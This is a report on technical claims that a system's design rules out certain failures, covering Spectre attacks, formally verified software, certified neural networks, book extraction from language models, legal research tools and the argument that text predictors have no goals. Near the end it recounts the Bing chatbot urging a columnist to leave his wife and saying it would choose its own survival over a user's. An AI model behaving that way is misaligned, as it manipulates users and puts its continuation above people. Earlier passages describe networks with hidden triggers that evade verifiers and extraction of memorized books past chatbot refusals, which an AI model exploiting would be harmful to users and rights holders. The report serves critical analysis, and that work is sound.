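Researchers were still finding new forms of Spectre in the second half of 2026, and on more kinds of processor. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center and KU Leuven showed that RISC-V chips from SiFive and T-Head were vulnerable to all the major variants. On one T-Head chip they read the Linux kernel's memory at 338 bytes per second. Some people had hoped that RISC-V, a newer and simpler family of processor designs, would be immune, but Mcilroy and colleagues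 had warned in 2019 that any processor that speculates might leak, regardless of its maker or instruction set. Software defences for Intel and Arm chips do not carry over directly, so makers of RISC-V chips still have much of the work to do.

On older families of chips, new attacks mostly get around existing defences. Many of those defences erase or isolate the processor's stored predictions before sensitive code runs. *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (Gordon, 2026) describes a flaw that Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT found in this approach. There is always a gap between the cleaning and the processor's use of a prediction, and other code can run in that gap. In one AMD defence, the gap was only two instructions long.

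The pair caused mispredictions on both Intel and AMD chips. On an AMD machine running a current version of Linux, they read protected memory at about five bytes per second and, in half of their attempts, copied the file that holds the system's hashed passwords. One of Intel's hardware protections worked on one generation of chips and failed on another, which suggests that chips with the same named defence may differ internally. Clearing the predictions a second time looks workable on AMD chips, but it might make the attack more reliable on some Intel chips.

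VUSec published another variant in September. It concerns just-in-time compilers, which turn a program into machine code while it runs and later reuse that code's memory. The processor may keep predictions about the old code and apply them to the code that replaces it. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that the variant affects chips from all three companies. The researchers built two complete attacks on the Linux kernel, and the one they demonstrated leaked 8 bytes per second on recent Intel chips despite every enabled defence.

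Their other results were more limited. They had only a proof of concept for Firefox. Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs in several languages, has a sandbox with a defence much like the one the Google team proved correct. The defence works only if the processor enters a piece of code at its beginning, and a stale prediction could make it jump past the protective instructions. But in the experiments, GraalVM's own activity erased the predictions before the researchers could use them.

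Chipmakers told VUSec that suitable mechanisms already existed and that software developers should apply them. Linux's developers did so, using a barrier instruction that is supposed to erase stored predictions. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) had found that on two Intel designs, faulty microcode caused this instruction to leave some predictions in place, so software that used the barrier exactly as Intel advised was still exposed.

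Such failures are common. *SpecIBT* (2026), which presents a formally verified defence against some forms of Spectre, attributes many of the successful attacks to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, unclear attacker models and overly optimistic assumptions. It notes that Spectre attacks still sometimes succeed even against the Linux kernel, despite years of work by many developers. A verified defence should remove many of the implementation mistakes, but its proof can only cover a model of the chip.

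Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, a team from MIT and AMD, similarly complain that existing fixes are often specific to one attack on one chip. They focus instead on what all these attacks require, a secret within reach of the mispredicted code. Their two techniques try to keep secrets out of reach whatever the processor predicts, much as site isolation does for web pages.

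## Formally verified systems: when the proof is right and the system still fails

A verified defence against Spectre can be no better than its model of the chip, and proofs about software have a similar limit. In formal verification, engineers write a specification in a logical language, write a program, and then prove mathematically that the program meets the specification on every input. Another program, called a proof checker, checks each step of the proof. A valid proof establishes the exclusion premise of a safe-by-design argument, but people still have to make sure that the proof's assumptions hold and that the specification describes what they want.

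Specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof of this. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to notice here, but harder to notice in the specification of a real system, which is far longer. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points out that nobody can prove that a specification has every property its users expect, because their expectations are informal.

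### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 was the first operating system kernel with a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification says. It is a microkernel, which does little besides controlling the hardware and keeping programs apart. Everything else, including file systems and device drivers, runs on top of it as ordinary programs. The kernel's developers completed the proof in 2009. According to Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, this took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C.

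In the original paper, Klein and twelve colleagues (2009) stated that they assumed the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were all correct, and wrote that "we prove everything else". Later proofs showed that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. For some processors, the developers also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler.

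seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's remaining assumptions, which include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the cache-management operations. The proofs also assume that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its hardware model, which do not include timing. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only to single-core configurations. The developers see the list as a benefit because a sceptic can check a few small, specific items instead of reading thousands of lines of code.

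### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, investigated how well such assumptions hold. In the systems they studied, several machines keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The machines follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and a machine can fail at any moment.

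The team studied three research prototypes. IronFleet implements MultiPaxos and Verdi implements Raft, which are both protocols that make a group of machines behave like a single server. Chapar offers a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause, so a user who can read a reply can also read the message it answers. One of the investigators, Xi Wang, had helped to create Verdi, so the team had no obvious motive to make the field look bad.

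The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, listed what each system seemed to assume, and looked for cases where those assumptions were false. They also built a tool that disturbed the network and file system in ways the operating system permits, such as duplicating messages. They checked each system for bugs they had found in the other two and for bugs already known from unverified systems. They also searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols. The work took more than eight months.

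"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol. Eleven were in the unverified code that passes messages and files between the verified program and the operating system, with eight in Verdi and three in Chapar. Nine of the eleven could make servers crash or hang, a bad failure for systems meant to keep a service running.

Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its connecting code used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If the network duplicated a message, a server could apply an old change on top of a newer one. If it lost a message, users of the receiving server might never see that update or later ones that depended on it. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that the system guarantees causal consistency if communication works as their model assumes. Because they had stated this assumption,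 the failure lies in the premise about the environment.

One of Verdi's crashes is harder to classify. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it catch up could run out of stack memory, which holds a program's unfinished function calls. The function that crashed had been generated from verified code. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably count this as a fault in the connecting layer's runtime, but code with a valid proof could still bring down the whole service.

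Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. The researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they already knew about the omission and their definition of correctness did not include this property. They added a comment to the code clarifying this. Whether or not this was a bug, someone who built a payment service on IronFleet might have assumed that the proof ruled out charging a customer twice. The other bug was in a Chapar test program, where a check could never fail because it repeated a condition the program had just tested.

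The last three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. The developers had packaged the prover, the program that searches for proofs, with incompatible libraries, so it crashed on startup. A build tool then treated the crash as a success, so it would approve any program, even one that asserted something false. Separately, the verifier reported no errors if a user interrupted it. These bugs threaten the structure premise because a developer could believe that a program had passed verification when nothing had checked it. All three were outside the part of the tools that does the logical reasoning.

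For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are large products with many users and features. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after such a long search is good, though not conclusive, evidence that verification worked. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, says "Maybe, we just don't know" about whether the verified parts might have had bugs.

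Those 12 bugs were only about 2 percent of the sample. Most of the others were in storage (230) and management tools (160), which the three verified prototypes mostly lacked. Verification had removed a kind of bug that is especially hard to avoid, but it did not cover most of the bugs in such products.

Fonseca and colleagues explain convincingly why they found no bugs in the protocols. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the program contains a mistake and another mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it, whereas a single mistake is enough in the connecting code. They therefore built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified parts, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

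### A verified compiler

An earlier study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, had found much the same. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. An output that differed from the rest was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

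One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified part that first reads the source program. Two more bugs came from the specification of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler rejected the numbers that were too large, as CompCert's developers had expected. In response to the reports, the main developer extended the proof to cover some of the unverified part.

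The middle of a compiler rearranges programs to make them faster. Csmith, which generates test programs, found bugs there in every other compiler tested but none in CompCert, despite about six years of processor time. This result is more impressive because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to concentrate on that part. But the generated programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the tests provide little evidence about how CompCert handles them.

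Csmith later found "nasty missing cases" in a newer version of CompCert that made the compiler stop with an internal error, according to a comment on *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Regehr, one of the Csmith researchers. These errors don't contradict the proof, which concerns the code CompCert produces when it succeeds. Users would also much rather have a compiler that stops than one that silently produces a faulty program.

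### The Wi-Fi handshake

In the previous examples, the system failed because of unverified code or a faulty specification. WPA2, the security protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, failed even though researchers had proved theorems about both of its main parts. When a phone joins a network, it and the router agree on a secret key through a "handshake", then use the key to encrypt their messages. Each message also needs a nonce, a number that the sender never uses twice with the same key. A counter supplies the nonces.

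In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with its messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as nobody else knows the key and no nonce repeats. (Proofs about encryption also rest on the assumed difficulty of certain mathematical problems, which a later section discusses.)

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced an attack called KRACK. An attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the nonce counter, so the device encrypted new messages with old nonces, and the attacker could then decrypt traffic without learning the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) why this did not contradict the proofs.

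The handshake proof established that the key stays secret. The encryption proofs established that messages stay secret if the key stays secret and no nonce repeats. Users needed their messages to stay secret, but nobody had proved that the handshake kept nonces from repeating. For anyone who relied on the handshake proof alone, the coverage premise failed, because a secret key does not guarantee secret messages. For the encryption proofs, the environment premise failed, because they had stated as a condition that no nonce repeats.

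Green also blamed the standard. It contained no formal description of the handshake, so programmers had to work from fragments of pseudocode, and the IEEE, the organisation behind it, made its standards hard for researchers to obtain. Some implementations made the problem worse. On Android 6, the attack could make the phone install a key of all zeros, so even K was false there. Green thought that people had not analysed the parts together because the number of cases grows so quickly. A reader who verifies software disagreed in the comments, writing that a combined proof would have been easy to produce, and would have exposed the flaw, if the IEEE had required one.

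Later events support Green. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures with only an informal argument that they worked, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different version. In 2018 the same pair found attacks that bypassed both their original countermeasures and the IEEE's version. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce KRACK. They found that mechanisms in the standard, which ran to more than 3,000 pages, interacted in ways that left little hope of analysing them separately, and that even a power-saving mode was relevant.

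Most earlier models of this kind assumed perfect encryption, so they could not represent an attacker who benefits from a repeated nonce. Cremers and colleagues dropped that assumption and found the known attacks when they modeled the protocol without countermeasures. After adding certain later countermeasures, they proved that the keys stayed secret and that the handshake authenticated both sides. The proof covers the design, so the implementation on a particular phone may still be flawed.

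### Certified neural networks

Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks, but some of those proofs were about a slightly different network from the one that runs. A common goal is to prove robustness. Suppose a network f correctly labels a photo x as a stop sign. A robustness certificate states that changing each pixel by at most some small amount ε cannot change the label, so f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within that limit.

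Many programs that issue such certificates treat f as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after almost every operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network performs millions of such operations, so if two labels have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the network outputs.

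*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed that floating-point rounding error can make certificates false. Jia and Rinard found images within the certified limit that the network labelled differently when it ran. The verifier was "complete", meaning that in exact arithmetic it would find a counterexample whenever one exists. The premise about the network's structure failed because the network on the computer was not quite the function in the proof. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and colleagues, 2021) described a network built with a hidden trigger that a complete verifier missed.

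Some verifiers track rounding errors, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this still doesn't guarantee how a deployed network will behave. Such a verifier can reliably bound the output that exact arithmetic would produce, but the deployed network's output depends on the precision and order of operations on its hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect these details and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

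How much this matters depends on who made the network. An honest developer can require a margin between the scores that is much larger than any plausible rounding error, and is then very unlikely to run into trouble. A buyer who uses a certificate to check a network from an untrusted supplier has a real problem, because the supplier can design the network to exploit rounding errors.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind would cover only small changes to particular images, so it would not show that the network recognises a stop sign half covered in snow. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, discussed in a later section, need specifications of much broader harms.

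### Flaws reported in 2026

In March 2026, Heiser wrote that verification leaves seL4 with no "crashes or other undefined behavior". In July, the developers fixed a critical flaw that let a sufficiently privileged program crash the kernel. According to the release notes for seL4 16.0.0 (2026), the flaw affected every earlier version on certain 32-bit Arm processors, including verified configurations. A cache operation could cause a fault inside the kernel, but the proof relied on the assumption that such operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour. Heiser's claim was defensible because the article made an exception for the proof's assumptions, but a reader could easily have remembered only the part about crashes.

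The same release fixed a less serious flaw, also in verified configurations, that could let one thread overwrite a value in a processor register that another was about to read. The overwrite could happen while the kernel was switching between threads, a step that the proof also assumes is correct. The most dangerous flaw was in an unverified configuration for Intel-type processors, where a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together run their own code with the kernel's full privileges.

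The pattern that Fonseca and colleagues found in 2017 therefore still held for seL4 in 2026. seL4's page on its proofs, written before this release, reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, but small defects in every class of unverified code. The lack of defects in the verified code is less informative than it looks, because if the proof is valid, that code cannot depart from its specification, and any failure has to count as a false assumption or a poor specification. The number of failures in verified configurations, which is low but not zero, matters more to a user.

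A bug in a proof checker would be more worrying, because it could undermine many proofs at once. MIT's notes link to a list of critical bugs in Coq, the checker used for Verdi and Chapar, and warn that users can easily accept an intermediate result without proving it. seL4's developers consider such an error very unlikely in their own case. Their main checker, Isabelle/HOL, depends on only a small amount of code being correct, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. They advise anyone worried about the proof to "be worried about the assumptions".

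Others in the field have become careful about what they promise. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023, last revised January 2026), a survey of more than 30 systems, deliberately never describes a program as "bug-free". It notes that a specification may be wrong or incomplete and its assumptions may not hold. Anjana Rajan, a keynote speaker at the seL4 Summit 2026, warned in an abstract that every component may behave as proven "while the system as a whole remains unpredictable".

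seL4's developers are also extending their proofs, and in doing so they discovered several of the faults that they fixed in July. But covering everything would be very expensive. Heiser says that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Dividing a system into k equal modules could ideally reduce the total to 1/k of that, but someone then has to prove that the modules are safe together, which is the step that was missing for WPA2.

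## Claims that a model cannot copy its training data or invent sources

Companies that build or sell language models have also argued that a system's design prevents certain failures, though without offering proofs. AI developers have told governments and courts that a trained model stores patterns, not copies of the works it learned from. Publishers of legal databases have told law firms that an AI research tool won't invent cases if it first retrieves real ones. Researchers have since tested both claims.

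### Patterns and copies

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make the right token more likely. Nobody puts the text itself into the model. If only general patterns in how people write remain afterwards, the model contains no novels or song lyrics and cannot reproduce them.

Companies have made this argument in stronger and weaker forms. The Copyright Alliance (2023), a group for copyright owners, quotes comments in which Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that training Claude was a "transformative use". TechSpot quotes a 2025 submission to the US government in which OpenAI wrote that its models "extract patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights" and "are trained to not replicate works", wording that describes an aim of training. According to Chambers' *The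 historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, OpenAI went further in a German court and argued that its models do not store specific texts at all.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much 14 models, whose weights anyone can download, had memorized of 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The researchers counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model, given the text just before it, had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it exactly.

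This test is stricter than it sounds, because the chance of reproducing the whole passage is the product of the chances for each token, p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀. To pass, a model must give each correct token a chance of about 87 percent on average. The researchers also tested a novel published after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage in it had as much as a one in a quadrillion chance of being reproduced.

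By this measure, Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of *1984*. It had memorized 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4 and 6 percent of that book. But most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, was suing Meta, could be recovered from any model.

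Averages across books hide these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled from Books3, and defendants have cited low averages like this to argue that memorization is a rare bug. Cooper and colleagues also had the model write out *Harry Potter* from beginning to end, and the result scored 0.992 for similarity to the real book, where 1 is a perfect match. The model could not look anything up, so the text must have come from its weights.

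Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025, using models that are now old. The researchers recovered 95.8 percent of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most of their experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less.

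The figure for GPT-4.1 is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Like the filters described earlier, a refusal limits what a model outputs without removing what it has stored, so the model had stored at least 4 percent.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models could recall long stretches of books after further training on other books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) disputes the measure behind the first paper's most striking claims, which concern near-total memorization of books.

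### Why training does not prevent copying

Training rewards a model for predicting text accurately, whether it does so by learning grammar and style or by memorizing the exact words. Memorizing a passage that appears on thousands of websites noticeably improves the model's predictions. Researchers do not fully understand why a model memorizes one text and not another, but they know that duplicates in the training data make memorization more likely, and developers can remove duplicates.

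The companies described the structure accurately, since a model is indeed a set of numbers adjusted to predict text. But a digital recording of a song is also a set of numbers. The exclusion premise was false because it relied on the unstated assumption that a model never learns a pattern as specific as a page of a particular book. Researchers had been extracting training text from language models since at least 2021, so the companies had reason to doubt this. (The argument that a system which only predicts text has no goals, covered in the next section, also draws a conclusion about what a model lacks from how it was trained.)

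A developer could truthfully make the narrower claim that most models retain little recoverable text from most of the books in their training data. To say more about a particular book, the developer would have to test how much of its text can be recovered from the model.

### The rulings in Munich and London

On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich agreed with GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It also agreed that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and held that this memorization was itself a reproduction under copyright law. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA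 won an injunction, information and damages, but lost a separate claim about altered lyrics that the chatbot had attributed to the wrong people. The case is pending before a higher court in Munich.

A week earlier, the English High Court had mostly ruled for Stability AI in a case about its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images had objected to the training itself, but dropped that claim after accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Its main remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, reports that on the evidence the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, and that claim failed. Getty got permission to appeal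 on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025).

These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had lyrics that a chatbot had reproduced largely intact, while the evidence in London was that the model's weights did not contain the photographs. Both findings fit the measurements of books, which showed that some models contain some works.

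The measurements do not clearly favour either side in court. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorized a book could legally be a derivative work of that book, and that each download might then be an infringing distribution unless fair use protects it. But memorization varies so much from book to book that authors will struggle to sue as a group. The legal meaning of "copy" is also unsettled. In comments to the Copyright Office, the publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2023) cited a 1908 Supreme Court decision that player pianos made no "copies" of music because people could not perceive the music in them. Congress reversed that decision the following year.

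### Legal tools that retrieve real cases

Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound right, called hallucinations. Lawyers know the problem mainly from briefs that cite cases no court ever decided. Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation as the solution. A tool built this way searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model with the user's question, and the model writes an answer with links to its sources.

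LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts" because it could only answer from reliable sources or not answer at all. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext in 2023, said that it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 about particular places or periods, 30 about simple facts, and 22 that contained a false assumption. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it included a false statement or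 cited a source that did not support the answer's claims. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17 percent. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60 percent of its answers were incomplete. Retrieval helped, since all three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without it.

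Most of the published examples of errors involve real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the state supreme court decision that struck it down. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that a case had established a rule when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. But it also invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Magesh and colleagues consider errors with real citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them.

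Errors can enter at either step. The search may return a document that uses similar words but comes from the wrong state or has since been overruled. The model may then misread a good document, for example by mistaking one party's argument for the court's decision, or rely on what it learned in training instead. Even when the search supplies the right text, nothing in the design forces each sentence of the answer to follow from it. The broad claims by Casetext and Thomson Reuters therefore depended on the false premise that the design ruled out such errors, although the study did not test CoCounsel itself.

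### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had used the wrong product. A spokesperson told Law360 that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for legal research and that Westlaw's tool was "the right tool for this work". LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the first version of the study had quoted an executive's phrase "nearly zero" without saying that it referred to the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested. This criticism was fair, but the company had refused three requests for access to that tool. When the company later granted access, the researchers found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated almost twice as often as the others.

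Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters replied that the study included types of questions that customers rarely ask, and that the company's own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy. He also noted that the product's home page had always warned of inaccuracies. He may be right about the questions, since the researchers designed theirs to probe for weaknesses. But even by the company's own figure, the tool is wrong about one time in ten, so it does not avoid hallucinations.

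LexisNexis defended a narrower claim in *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses*, writing that it promised "not perfection" but that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Its product chief told Legal Dive that "linked" means a user can open the source through a hyperlink. On this reading, the claim is that every link leads to a real document, which ordinary software can enforce by looking up each citation in the database, whatever the model writes. The coverage premise is still false, because lawyers also need the document to support the sentence that cites it. Magesh and colleagues note that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet this standard.

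### Newer tests

The study is now more than two years old. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court filings with hallucinated material, calls the study's figures outdated and says current tools are much better but still hallucinate sometimes. He gives no error rates.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports hallucination rates for eight research systems, not commercial products. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or wrong claim in 8 percent of its answers about a national civil code and 20 percent of those about the EU's data protection law. The worst systems, which used a small Llama model, made such claims in nearly half of their answers. Only about 1.5 percent of the best system's individual claims about data protection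 were unsupported or wrong, but its answers averaged 18 claims each. Replacing the search method while keeping GPT-5 raised the share of faulty answers about that law from 20 to 36 percent.

Court records show that the problem persists, but not how much of it comes from tools with retrieval. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *Attorneys Are Blaming Legal AI* (2026), only about a tenth of the entries in Charlotin's database name the tool, most often ChatGPT. But *Commit or Abstain?* also mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal points from one of Westlaw's AI tools without checking them.

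Most vendors have stopped promising that their tools don't hallucinate. Charlotin found that LexisNexis had changed the title of a 2024 blog post from "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" to one that says "Trustworthy" instead. At least one lawyer had quoted the original post in court to explain why they had relied on the tool, and the court fined the lawyer $3,500.

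## The argument that a system which only predicts text has no goals

People who claimed that models keep no copies inferred what a model lacks from how developers had trained it. A more ambitious argument of the same kind is that a language model has no goals because it was trained only to predict text. If this is right, the model would have no reason to deceive anyone, resist a shutdown or break into a computer, and people could stop worrying about that whole class of accidents.

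The argument is that a language model has no goals because developers train it only to predict text, and a predictor estimates what is likely to come next without trying to bring anything about. Its conclusion is that a language model cannot cause the harm in question, because that harm comes from systems that pursue goals of their own. In the terms used earlier for the word counter, training on prediction alone is the structure, having goals is the failure that the structure supposedly rules out, and damage done in pursuit of a goal is the harm. People who made the argument seldom stated assumptions about how others would use the model.

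The mathematics of training gives the argument some support. Training makes the correct next token more likely by reducing the loss, −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual token xₜ given the tokens before it. The text already exists, so the model's prediction cannot change it. A pundit who predicts that a bank will fail might help cause the failure, and so turn out to be right. A model trained this way never has that opportunity, so training never reinforces attempts to influence anything.

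The philosopher David Chalmers stated the middle step in 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, a large model trained only on prediction. He wrote that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent" and does not seem to have "goals or preferences beyond completing text". Some people on AI safety forums then drew a conclusion about safety. They reasoned that agents seemed dangerous, so it seemed wise to build something intelligent that was not an agent, and language models looked like a good candidate. Even researchers worried about AI often agreed that a pure text predictor was unlikely to seek power. They expected the trouble to start when developers combined language models with other kinds of training.

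A cruder version of the argument reached a wider public in June 2025, when Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Harper's main point was that the models understand nothing. But in a reply for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper notes that the claim, if true, would also be grounds for dismissing warnings that AI might act against human interests.

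This argument fits the subject of this report less closely than Sun's claims about Java, because nobody making it was selling a product or offering a guarantee. But it was on record before the failures and is specific enough to test.

### Predicting people who have goals

The text that models learn from is full of people who want things. A model predicts the next line of a negotiation better if it can infer what each side wants. To continue the record of a chess game between two masters accurately, a model has to predict moves that a player trying to win would make. Anyone who plays against those predicted moves faces an opponent that behaves as if it wants to win.

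The "simulators" account, which AI safety researchers were discussing before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, generalizes from this by separating the model from the characters in the text it produces. The model resembles the laws of physics, and the characters resemble things that happen under those laws. A character can plan, threaten and persuade, while the model has no stake in whether the character succeeds. On this account, a predictor can produce characters with any goals, and only the model's ability limits how competently they pursue them.

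If that is right, the claim that the model has no goals could be true and still offer little protection. Chalmers noticed this in 2020 and suggested that GPT-3 might be "an engine that can be used under the hood to drive many agents".

*Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, a forum post, accepts much of the account but objects that a model spreads its predictions over every source that could have produced the text so far, rather than simulating a single imagined scene. The post's example is the opening of a news story in which the politician John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. The post roughly estimates that one of OpenAI's older models assigned a probability of about 90 percent to the story coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The model presumably did not assign a high probability to any one of the paper's writers.

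The post's other objection, which matters more for safety, is that a model can predict human text very well and still produce text that no human would write. Suppose someone alters a good model so that, at every step, it gives a 1 percent probability to a symbol that never occurs in human writing. Its loss on human text rises by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens, the symbol will appear with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996. Because the training text never contains the symbol, the model could write anything after it without further increasing its loss.

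The example is artificial, and a perfect predictor would not have this problem. But every real model is imperfect, and people now let models run for very long stretches on their own output. Low error on human text is weak evidence of how a model will behave in those conditions. Some readers replied that the simulators account is still useful because it keeps people from confusing a model with its characters.

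Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023 using a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, gave the public its first memorable example of a character with apparent desires. In a long conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over the student's if it had to choose. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and that the model sometimes adopted the tone of the questions. The company then limited conversations to five turns.

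Microsoft's explanation is consistent with the model continuing a melodrama that its users had helped to write. The chatbot could search the web but do little else, so it did not carry out its threats. The episode is poor evidence about systems that only predict text, because Microsoft published few details of the training and instructions it had added.

### What developers add to the predictor

By the time of the Bing episode, the claim that developers train a model only to predict text was already false for ChatGPT, the best-known product. OpenAI had trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use automatic graders, such as tests that code has to pass.

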